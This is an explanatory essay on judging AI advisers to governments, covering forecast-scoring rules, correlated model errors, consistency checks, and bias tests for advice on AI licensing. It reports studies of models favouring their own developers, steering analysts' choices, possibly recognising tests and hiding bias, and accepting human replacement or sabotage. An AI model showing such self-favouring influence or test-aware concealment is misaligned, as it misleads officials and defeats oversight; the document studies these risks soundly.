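These rules don't depend on the true answer, so it isn't obvious why forecasters would do research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so the three could win without doing any work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, they have to do it too to match her.

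This argument assumes that the prize is worth the effort and that careful work leads everyone to the same answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the Schelling point.

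Forecasters who are scored on matching another team's answer can still do well by being dishonest. Friends on opposite teams can agree on a number. Someone who thinks the other team is too optimistic scores better by shading their own answer to match, and someone with rare evidence scores better by ignoring it if the other team won't find it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if only one person in a thousand would have a particular insight, a team of 50 would miss it about 95% of the time.

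### How it worked with people

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people online and 17 superforecasters. They asked ten questions about the end of that month, including questions on COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned the online participants to three groups, which differed only in how people could win a $100 prize. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

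| Group | Who won the prizes | Error of middle estimates | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scoring | Those closest to the actual results | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Those closest to the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | People drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | Those closest to the actual results | −0.87 | −0.82 |

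Reciprocal scoring produced middle estimates that were about as accurate as those from outcome scoring and clearly better than the control group's. It did slightly worse when the researchers scored the whole range.

The experiment is good evidence that people will work to match a panel they respect. But the superforecasters on that panel were competing to be closest to the actual results. A panel answering questions about 2046 can't compete that way, so the experiment doesn't show that two teams who can only try to match each other will reach the right answers.

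A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters underestimated the two figures that could be checked, total American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. For 2020, their combined median forecast was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, they forecast about 110,000, but the country had already reported almost 317,000 by late September. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though many real orders were looser than the one in the question.

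Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. They put the average difference at only 15%, so dishonesty probably explains little of the agreement. A simpler explanation is that both teams read the same news and the same epidemiological models.

### Gold and silver standards

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call a score against the actual outcome a gold-standard measure. Silver-standard measures are intersubjective and can cover things with no outcome to check, such as whether an explanation is insightful or a question is worth asking. The researchers would trust a silver-standard measure only where it has reduced random variation or bias in people's estimates or helped to predict checkable facts.

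They also propose "shadowing", which pairs every long-range question with a request to predict the other team's median, so forecasters get feedback within days instead of decades.

A ministry could use the same pairing to assess an AI adviser. Suppose the adviser gives a 40% chance that electricity demand will double by 2046 and correctly predicts that a panel of experts will say 20%. The ministry could collect other cases where the adviser correctly predicts the panel's view but disagrees with it, using questions that resolve within a year, and count how often the adviser was closer to the truth. If it usually was, its 2046 forecast deserves consideration, although the ministry would again be assuming that short-range accuracy carries over to the long range.

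### Rewarding the surprisingly common answer

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, tries to make people give their honest opinions when nobody can check them. Each person chooses an answer and also predicts what share of people will choose each option. An answer earns an information score of

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 40% of people choose an answer and the prediction was 25%, everyone who chose it earns ln(0.40 / 0.25) = ln 1.6, or about 0.47. If there was only one other option, with a predicted share of 75%, the 60% who chose it earn ln 0.8, or about −0.22. The less popular answer wins because it was more common than people expected.

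People also earn a score for the accuracy of their predictions. With *m* options, this score is

*α* Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ),

where *x*ⱼ is the actual share for option *j*, *p*ⱼ is the person's prediction, *α* sets how much predictions count, and the sum runs over all *m* options. The highest possible score is zero, for predicting every share exactly.

Honest answers should score well because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who privately favours nuclear power will usually predict more support for it than an opponent would. The supporter should therefore expect the average prediction, which includes opponents' predictions, to be too low, and should see the honest answer as the one most likely to be surprisingly common.

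Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, tested this by asking nearly 4,000 people to toss a coin five times in private and paying them a cent for each head they reported. Tails made up 43% of the reported tosses without the truth serum and 47% with it, compared with the 50% that honest reporting should produce.

Some of that improvement may have come from the warning rather than the formula. The researchers told participants that an algorithm would assess their honesty, but didn't explain how it worked. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people the scores made them report their rolls only slightly more honestly than the warning alone did, and the difference could have been due to chance.

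According to *Eliciting health beliefs*, the method also needs a large and varied pool of respondents who start from similar assumptions, and it gives them the extra work of predicting other people's answers. The more serious limit for long-term strategy is that the method rewards honesty, and even a large group of energy experts can be honest but wrong about fusion.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

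Agreement among judges is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. AI models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, so they may share mistakes that no amount of agreement would reveal.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. When two models in the first set were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, the rates were 42% and about 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

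Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are tempting and people might converge on them too. But whatever the cause, shared errors are a problem for a ministry that treats agreement as a sign of truth. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

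Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas earlier research typically found 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula for averaging correlated judges, three forecasts with errors this correlated are worth only about 1.2 independent ones.

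That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the gap between the probability and the outcome, so luck affects every forecaster's error at once. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have identical errors even though neither made a mistake. The models' shared bias is more worrying. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would leave that bias in place. These are older models, and some may have remembered outcomes from their training, though the correlation was about the same when Spiro removed the most suspicious questions.

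Buying advice from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. How often two models accept the same false claim depends on how often each is wrong and on the correlation between their errors:

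shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *r* is the correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered *r* from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, that lowers the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If *r* stays at 0.36 but each model accepts 15%, the share falls to 6.8%. So a ministry could gain more from two accurate models of the same family than from two less accurate ones of different families.

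In the experiment itself, pairing across families had even less effect. Shared error fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Larger panels have the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli that found nine leading AI judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

### Copies that agree without talking

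Reciprocal scoring works especially badly if both teams include copies of the same model. Even if the organisers stop them from communicating, the copies will tend to give much the same answer to the same question because they have the same weights. If both teams have a median of 30%, every copy that answers close to 30% will get an excellent score, whether the best estimate is 5% or 70%.

Using the score in training could make this worse. If every copy learned to answer 50% to every question, they would all get perfect scores. Anna's presence should prevent this lazy equilibrium, but a copy of the same model can't fill her role because it would learn the same habit.

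Bayesian truth serum fails differently. If every copy chooses the same answer and predicts that all the others will too, the information score is ln(1 / 1) = 0 whether the answer is right or wrong.

A panel of proven human forecasters could take Anna's role, provided they don't consult the same models. The AI adviser would then have to predict what careful people think. But this score, like any score for agreement with experts, would reward the adviser for repeating the experts' mistakes.

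### Checking answers against each other

A judge who doesn't trust any panel can use a consistency check, which tests whether the adviser's answers to related questions fit together logically. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

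They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, on questions whose answers will be known by 2050. The table gives the share of cases with a serious violation.

| Check | Example of what should hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
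| Change over time | The forecast number of people who have climbed Everest never falls | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | The chances of two events fit the chance of each if the other happens | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. The researchers repeated identical questions and found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the serious violations on the rewording check.

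An adviser that contradicts itself can still be useful. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level. In rare cases, rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%, even though the position was equivalent. Leela still plays better than any person whose evaluations are perfectly consistent. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to distrust the answers involved, but not to prefer a weaker adviser that is consistent.

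### A bet the adviser can't win

Betting gives a way to measure how bad a contradiction is. Suppose an adviser gives these three forecasts for the next ten years:

- a 30% chance that a foreign supplier cuts off gas (A)
- a 50% chance that the government rations electricity (B) if the supplier does so
- a 25% chance that both happen

The first two forecasts imply that the chance of both is 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%, which conflicts with the 25%. If the adviser is willing to bet at its own odds, a trader can exploit the gap with three bets:

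1. Sell the adviser a ticket for £25 that pays £100 if both events happen.
2. Buy a ticket from the adviser for £15 that pays £50 if the supplier cuts off gas.
3. Pay the adviser £50 for a ticket that pays £100 if there is a cut-off and rationing. If there is no cut-off, the adviser refunds the £50.

| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | +£25 | −£15 | £0 | £10 |
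| Cut-off without rationing | +£25 | +£35 | −£50 | £10 |
| Cut-off and rationing | −£75 | +£35 | +£50 | £10 |

The trader makes £10 whatever happens, without knowing anything about gas. The profit comes from the 10-point gap between 25% and 15%. It would disappear if the adviser lowered its third forecast to 15% or raised its first to 50%. The bets show that the forecasts are inconsistent, but not which one to change.

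### How well consistency tracks accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a more refined version of this guaranteed profit to score AI forecasters on ten kinds of consistency check. They then tested whether forecasters that contradicted themselves more also had worse Brier scores, using 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that an AI system had written from news reports.

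The check in the gas example, which compares conditional forecasts with joint ones, did best. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Combining all ten checks gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and on how the researchers measured inconsistency. Other checks did not help predict accuracy, and on the news questions, forecasters that failed the opposites check more often tended to be slightly more accurate.

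These figures come from a small group of forecasters, all using models from 2024 or earlier. Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. But general ability doesn't seem to explain the whole link, since errors on a standard knowledge test correlated at only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score on the same two sets of questions.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more consistent also makes it more accurate by adjusting a model's answers to fit together better. The model improved on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. In the earlier study, prompting GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite cut serious violations on the check for opposite questions from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

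Training for accuracy seems to work better. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 questions with known outcomes. Its forecasts became more accurate, and its long-term forecasts became much more consistent. This suggests that consistency is partly a by-product of understanding the world. If so, consistency is more informative about advisers whose developers haven't trained them to pass consistency checks.

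An adviser can pass some checks without understanding the questions. If it answers 50% to everything, it will always pass the opposites and rewording checks. It will fail the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%, which may partly explain why that check was more informative. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random, or having a second AI system look for the ones an adviser is most likely to fail. They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so researchers will be able to see whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over several years.

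### Consistent and wrong

An adviser can pass even the hardest consistency check and still be badly wrong. Suppose another adviser gives a 90% chance of a gas cut-off, a 10% chance of no cut-off, a 90% chance of rationing if the gas is cut off, and an 81% chance of both. These answers are consistent, so no trader can guarantee a profit by betting against them. But if the best estimate of a cut-off is 30%, this adviser's expected Brier score on that question is 0.57, worse than the 0.21 for the adviser that contradicted itself.

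Consistency checks also miss some of the mistakes that models share. Gorbett and colleagues paired each false claim with its true opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, and a tester can discover this without knowing which number is larger. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look just like a correct consensus. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

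Inconsistency therefore proves that the advice has a fault. A ministry can use these checks to find answers that need more work, and perhaps to reject an adviser that fails them far more often than its rivals. But an adviser can be consistent and still wrong, so the ministry shouldn't treat a perfect score as evidence that a forecast for 2046 is right.

An inconsistency proves a fault only if the questions are related in the way the tester thinks. Fluri and colleagues warn that their method isn't suited to forecasts that can change the outcome they predict. An adviser in Cape Town could reasonably have given a 90% chance that the taps would run dry if its forecast stayed secret, and 10% if the city published it. A tester who treated those as the same question would wrongly find a contradiction.

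### Questions about values

Consistency checks may be more useful for questions about values, where waiting wouldn't give an answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. People disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks that a longer criminal record should improve a suspect's chances. In 78 cases, the model refused bail and then granted it when the researchers made the record worse. They could find these faults without deciding what the right bail policy was.

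A ministry could examine how an adviser treats future generations in the same way. Suppose the adviser values preventing £1 million of flood damage a century from now at £370,000, which implies a discount rate of 1% a year. In a separate report, it values preventing £1 million of damage from buried nuclear waste, also in a century, at £20,000, which implies 4%. The ministry can ask what justifies the difference. There might be a good reason, such as the floods being likely to strike when people are poorer. If there isn't, one of the figures has to change, and ministers should decide which. An adviser that used either rate throughout would pass the check.

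Preferences can also be circular. An adviser might recommend reactors over wind, wind over gas, and gas over reactors. If a government followed each recommendation and paid £1 million for every switch, it would end up back at its original plan and be £3 million poorer. Testers can find such circles by asking about two options at a time in separate conversations, as long as the facts and goals stay the same.

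Bayesian truth serum is better suited to questions such as how much to sacrifice for people not yet born than to forecasts about fusion, because people's honest opinions on such questions are useful in themselves. Using it in a survey could help a ministry find out what citizens really think, but not whether people not yet born would consider the amount fair.

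## AI advice about how to govern AI

Questions about values usually reach governments mixed with facts and forecasts. For example, many governments now face the question of whether to require licences for the most advanced AI models. Under a licensing law, a developer would need a regulator's permission to release a model above some threshold, and the regulator could refuse or withdraw that permission. A ministry could ask an AI system for advice on such a law, but the system would probably come from a company that would need a licence.

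### Taking the question apart

The ministry can judge some parts of the answer much better than others, so it should ask for them separately.

| Part of the question | Example | How to judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that anyone can check now | Have AI agents escaped from their testing environments? | Look it up |
| Forecasts that will resolve | Will more than ten companies be able to build a leading model by the end of 2029? | Calculate a Brier score in 2030 |
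| Effects that nobody can observe | If the government requires licences, how many accidents would have happened without them? | Test the argument and its assumptions |
| Values | How long a delay to new medicines is a lower risk of disaster worth? | Leave it to ministers and voters |

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) mentions recent incidents involving agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google.

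The recommendation can depend on the effects that nobody can observe. Suppose licences would cost the economy £20 billion over ten years, and an adviser estimates that they would cut the chance of a serious AI accident in that time from 6% to 4%. Licences would then be worth their cost if an accident did more than £1 trillion of damage, because 2% of £1 trillion is £20 billion. If they cut the chance by only one percentage point, the accident would have to do more than £2 trillion of damage.

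Nobody can observe that difference, and a ministry would learn very little from ten years without an accident. Such a decade is 96% likely if the licences work as the adviser expects and 94% likely if they do nothing. A ministry that started with even odds on whether licences work should be only 50.5% confident that they do after an accident-free decade. Because the recommendation depends on one number that nobody can check, an adviser could recommend either policy and still get every checkable fact right.

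### What makes this case hard

AI developers have a commercial and political stake in how AI is governed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published an essay on what AI legislation needs to include. A leading developer would have to spend time and money on licences, but licences could also keep smaller rivals out of the market. The ministry therefore can't detect bias just by checking whether the adviser opposes licences.

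The advice also concerns AI systems themselves. For example, a licence might limit what a model may do without human approval, and a model could tend to favour or oppose such limits regardless of what its developer wants.

A warning can change the outcome, as with Cape Town's water. It could lead to rules that prevent an accident, but it could also make an accident more likely if developers rushed to release models before the rules took effect.

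Past technologies are an uncertain guide to governing AI. Nuclear regulators can track uranium because it is scarce and hard to produce, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Drug regulators rely on trials before approval, but Régis and colleagues warn that an AI system's behaviour in controlled tests doesn't always predict what it will do in use. They still think governments can learn from how other fields act under uncertainty. That seems right, since the history of medicine may help a ministry design a regulator even if it can't show how likely an AI disaster is.

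Experts don't agree on an answer either. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, published in July 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports a survey of more than 350 foreign policy experts. Of these, 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build the most advanced models in 2035, while the other 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. The experts answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60.

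CFR suggests that the two camps disagree about the technology. One expects progress to keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs to make advanced models small and cheap. This matters for licensing because a regulator could inspect three companies closely but would struggle to find every developer if there were dozens around the world. An adviser scored on how close it came to the experts' average would do best with an answer near the middle, even though hardly any of the experts believe that answer.

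The experts agreed more about governance. More than 80% scored the coherence of AI rules in 2035 below 50, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. More than 70% thought a serious accident would make the rules more coherent. If they are right, a warning that prevents an accident at home could also prevent the event most likely to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

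### What researchers know about models' leanings

Language models often recommend AI even when the request doesn't mention it. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus gave 11 models 100 requests for advice on investments, study, careers and start-ups (*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). Each answer was a ranked list of five suggestions. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place.

That could be good advice, since nobody knows how often a wise adviser would suggest AI. The researchers therefore also asked for salary estimates, to compare with official US records. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. In 495 matched pairs, the AI jobs did pay 2.7% more, but changing only the job title to the AI version raised the models' estimates by 10.2%, nearly four times the actual difference.

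All 11 models overestimated AI salaries by more than they overestimated other salaries. The researchers gave the models no search tools and switched off or minimised their reasoning where they could, so an AI adviser with search tools and fuller reasoning might make smaller errors. The study didn't cover regulation, but a model that overrates AI could also overestimate what a country loses by delaying AI.

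In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) report the most thorough study of models' bias towards their own developers. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then used 25 types of prompt to have 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. AI graders scored how favourable each answer was without being told which model had written it.

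Some models are more favourable to every developer, and some scandals are worse than others, so simple averages would be misleading. The researchers adjusted for how favourable each model was in general and how favourably the models treated each story. They then measured how much more favourable a model was when the story was about its own developer. A score of 0 means no special treatment, and 1 would mean complete favour towards its own developer and complete disfavour towards all others.

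| Developer | Favour towards own developer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of favouritism is strong for the top four companies, and there is none for the other three. On the graders' 1-to-5 scale, xAI's figure equals about 0.6 points and OpenAI's about 0.14. Someone reading a single answer could easily miss effects of this size.

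In one case, Finke and Casper gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a news report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered that it wasn't, and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own use of data. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable. The answer may still be right, since an accusation from a competitor is weak evidence.

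Among the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest models showed the least. That could mean developers are fixing the problem, or that newer models are better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models raised the possibility that they were being tested.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (2026), a review written by ChatGPT and published by Hetzscholdt, describes a smaller study in which Michael Conklin found no systematic self-interest in 26 measurements on legal, reputational and commercial questions. The review also describes an audit by Dubash and Friedler, in which AI assistants ranked models from their own provider about 0.2 places higher than performance tests predicted. The effect was clearest for OpenAI. The review included this result even though it is unflattering to OpenAI, but a ministry should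 still check the review against the original studies because an OpenAI model wrote it.

The evidence on AI strategy itself is much thinner. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) asked models to make choices about the long-term future, including how to run a leading AI company and how to distribute charitable funds. Gundlach wrote some of the questions, using OpenAI's Astra to refine the wording, and adapted others from an existing collection of hard cases.

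The models gave surprisingly similar answers to many of the questions. They were fairly accepting of futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, in some cases even when the humans hadn't chosen this. They also generally accepted people handing decisions over to AI in exchange for large enough gains in welfare. But they rejected bargains with rogue AI systems, and some endorsed extreme measures, including sabotage, against a perceived AI threat. Some would recommend pausing AI development when economic growth was extremely high. The models disagreed more about how to enforce a pause and about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out.

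Gundlach calls the evaluation preliminary. It took about two weeks, was designed to cost less than $20 to run, and relied on code written by language models. Gundlach hopes to make the questions more realistic and test how robust the answers are. Robustness matters because Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that framing a prompt differently can reliably change how models divide money in economic games. Gundlach's results are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting what a model will recommend on licences.

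### How a leaning reaches a decision

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a study that Gundlach cites, suggests that these concerns matter even when a ministry leaves the decision to an official. Fifty professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for a realistic statistical analysis, and 86% of the time they chose the option that the agent favoured.

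Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes how the analysts evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make five decisions, each with two reasonable options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The last was whether to expand the programme or end it. For each decision, a coin toss secretly determined which option the agent would favour.

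If the agent had had no influence, the analysts would have matched the coin about half the time, whatever their own views. We would expect a match rate of 86% if the coin determined about 72% of the decisions and had no effect on the other 28%, since 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86.

More than three-quarters of the analysts repeated the AI's arguments when they explained their choices, but only 15% mentioned the AI in any explanation. About half of those later surveyed said the final recommendation reflected their own ideas more than the AI's. A ministry therefore can't measure an AI adviser's influence just by asking its officials.

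The analysts may have given way easily because both options were reasonable and the cooperative was fictional. An official with firm views on AI might resist more. But a study of licensing involves many small choices that seem technical, such as which models count as "most advanced", which countries to compare and how many years of costs to include. A leaning could affect each of these choices before anyone discusses the recommendation.

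### Leanings, errors and motives

An error is a claim that conflicts with the facts, such as a wrong date for another country's licensing law. A leaning is a consistent tendency to favour one side when the evidence allows more than one answer. A model that recommends licences in 95 out of 100 versions of the question has a leaning, but it isn't necessarily wrong, because licences may be a good idea in most of those versions. The researchers could tell that the salary estimates were errors because they had records to check them against.

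A leaning can cause errors, and the ministry should correct those like any others. But correcting every factual mistake won't remove the leaning, because an adviser can still choose which accurate facts to include.

People may also suspect that a model favours AI because it has a motive to gain power for itself. A simpler explanation is that it has a trained opinion, a pattern of answers it picked up from its training text or the way its developer shaped it. A motive would be a goal that guides the model's behaviour across many tasks, including those where nobody has asked for its opinion.

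Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that five leading models had consistent preferences between entities. All five gave donation advice in line with those preferences, even when the simulated user had other priorities. They were also more likely to refuse requests involving entities they ranked lower.

The preferences hardly affected the models' performance. On a question-answering test, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant difference. The researchers found no sign of an effect on more complex tasks. The preferences look more like trained opinions than a general drive to help a favourite, though the results can't rule out a motive that appears only when the stakes are higher.

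*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) proposes another test. If a model cares about its own welfare, its choices should be coherent, and its trade-offs should change with how severe the consequences are for it. A tester could adapt this by gradually raising the public benefit of a licence that would restrict the adviser. If the adviser needs a far larger benefit to accept this licence than to accept one that restricts something else, it is giving extra weight to its own freedom. But that pattern could come from training text in which people argue for AI rights.

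Finke and Casper consider three possible causes of the favouritism they found. A company may have deliberately trained or instructed its model to protect its reputation. It may have trained the model to do this by accident, for instance by using staff documents that praise the company. Or the model may have developed the goal without anyone intending it. These explanations can overlap, and the experiment can't show which of them are true.

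The cause of the bias matters little to an official reading a single memo, since the memo is biased either way, but it matters more for testing. A trained opinion will probably appear in tests as well as in normal use, while a model with a motive might hide its bias whenever it recognises a test. Some tests should therefore look like routine work, with the altered details included in an ordinary request.

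### Tests that a ministry can run now

Telling the adviser to be neutral is the easiest remedy, but it may not help much. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested how older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini linked good and bad words with their own names and each other's. Instructions to be unbiased had very little effect.

A name-swap test changes only the developer's name between versions of a question. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records and its developer waits nine days to report it. A ministry asks an AI adviser whether the regulator should suspend the developer's licence, naming the adviser's own developer in some versions and a rival in others. The incident should be invented, because the adviser may already know who was responsible for a real one.

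If the adviser is gentler with its own developer, that could be because the company has a better safety record. To check, the ministry can give the same versions to models from other developers. If those models are also gentler with that company, its record may be the reason, but if only its own model is, favouritism is more likely.

A reversed-benefit test changes who gains from a policy while keeping its effects on the public the same. Suppose a ministry asks advisers from two developers about a licensing plan 100 times in each version. These results are invented:

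| Version of the plan | Developer A's model recommends it | Developer B's model recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention who gains | 52 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| Costs A much more than B | 38 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Costs B much more than A | 64 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

In the original version, both advisers look balanced and agree. But in the altered versions, each tends to recommend the plan when it mainly hurts the other developer. Differences this large would rarely happen by chance.

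The ministry can test for a leaning towards AI in much the same way. It could ask the adviser whether people or an AI system should inspect licence applications, describing one option as cheaper and the other as more accurate, and then ask again with the descriptions swapped. An adviser that prefers the AI system both times is responding to more than cost and accuracy.

Small leanings take many answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 65% in how often an adviser recommends licences, a ministry would need about 170 answers to each version. For a change from 50% to 54%, it would need about 2,400. It should also vary the wording and the incident, because thousands of answers to one prompt only show how the model responds to that prompt.

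Comparing models from rival developers can reveal leanings that the models don't share. Finke and Casper suggest that for political subjects, researchers use systems from more than one company or no AI at all. But rivals' models may all overstate what licences would cost the industry, because they share many mistakes and their developers all have an interest in selling AI. A ministry could compare their estimates with what licensing has cost in other industries, though the comparison would be rough.

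The ministry also needs a fair way to grade the memos. It could ask a supporter and an opponent of licensing to write the grading standard together before they see any advice. Each would list the facts that a competent memo must include, the best arguments for their side and the evidence that would change their mind. They might agree that a memo must estimate the cost to small developers and explain how the regulator would find unlicensed models. Where they disagree about values, the standard could require each memo to present both positions and explain how its recommendation depends on them.

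This makes it harder for one side to treat its own opinions as signs of quality. The best memo may still be wrong, because the two authors may share a mistake, and the truth needn't lie halfway between their views. Two people who disagree about licences might both expect only three companies to lead the field in 2035, so the ministry should add someone from the other half of CFR's experts.

### Human advisers also have stakes

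Many people would object that this holds AI advisers to a higher standard than human ones. A former employee of an AI company may own its shares, a professor may depend on its grants, and a campaigner may have built a career on warning about AI. CFR's experts named regulatory capture, in which an industry gains power over its regulators, among their top concerns, and that can happen without AI advice. A ministry that listened only to people with no stake in AI would lose much of the available expertise.

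The objection is right that a stake shouldn't disqualify an adviser, but an AI adviser's bias can spread much further than a person's. Finke and Casper point out that people's biases vary, whereas a model's biases are the same in hundreds of millions of copies. Ten departments that use the same model will therefore get advice that is biased in the same direction.

A developer can also change its model's leanings quickly and without telling anyone. Finke and Casper give the example of Grok. Its developer, xAI, has acknowledged that Grok's standing instructions were changed to suppress sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A ministry that has tested an AI adviser should therefore test it again after every update.

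An AI adviser's interests are also harder to find out than a human's. A human adviser can declare shares and past employers, and may lose their reputation or break the law by hiding them. We know who built a model, but not how that affects its advice.

One large advantage of AI advisers is that a ministry can test them far more thoroughly than it can test a person. A model that has passed careful name-swap tests may therefore deserve more trust on the point tested than an expert who has only signed a declaration of interests, but an untested model has neither test results nor a declaration to support it.

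### Preparing for several futures

A ministry can design a law without first deciding which experts are right about 2035. In July 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI. Aldane reports in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that the office described them as "a structured way of exploring plausible AI futures" that would support more robust policies.

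A ministry could use such scenarios to test, for example, a law that requires a licence for any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. The five futures below are invented and are not the government's own.

| Future | How the licence could fail | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies build all the leading models | The regulator comes to depend on their staff and advice | Pay for independent testers and publish their findings |
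| Dozens of developers in many countries build them | Most models in use have no licence | Regulate dangerous uses as well as developers |
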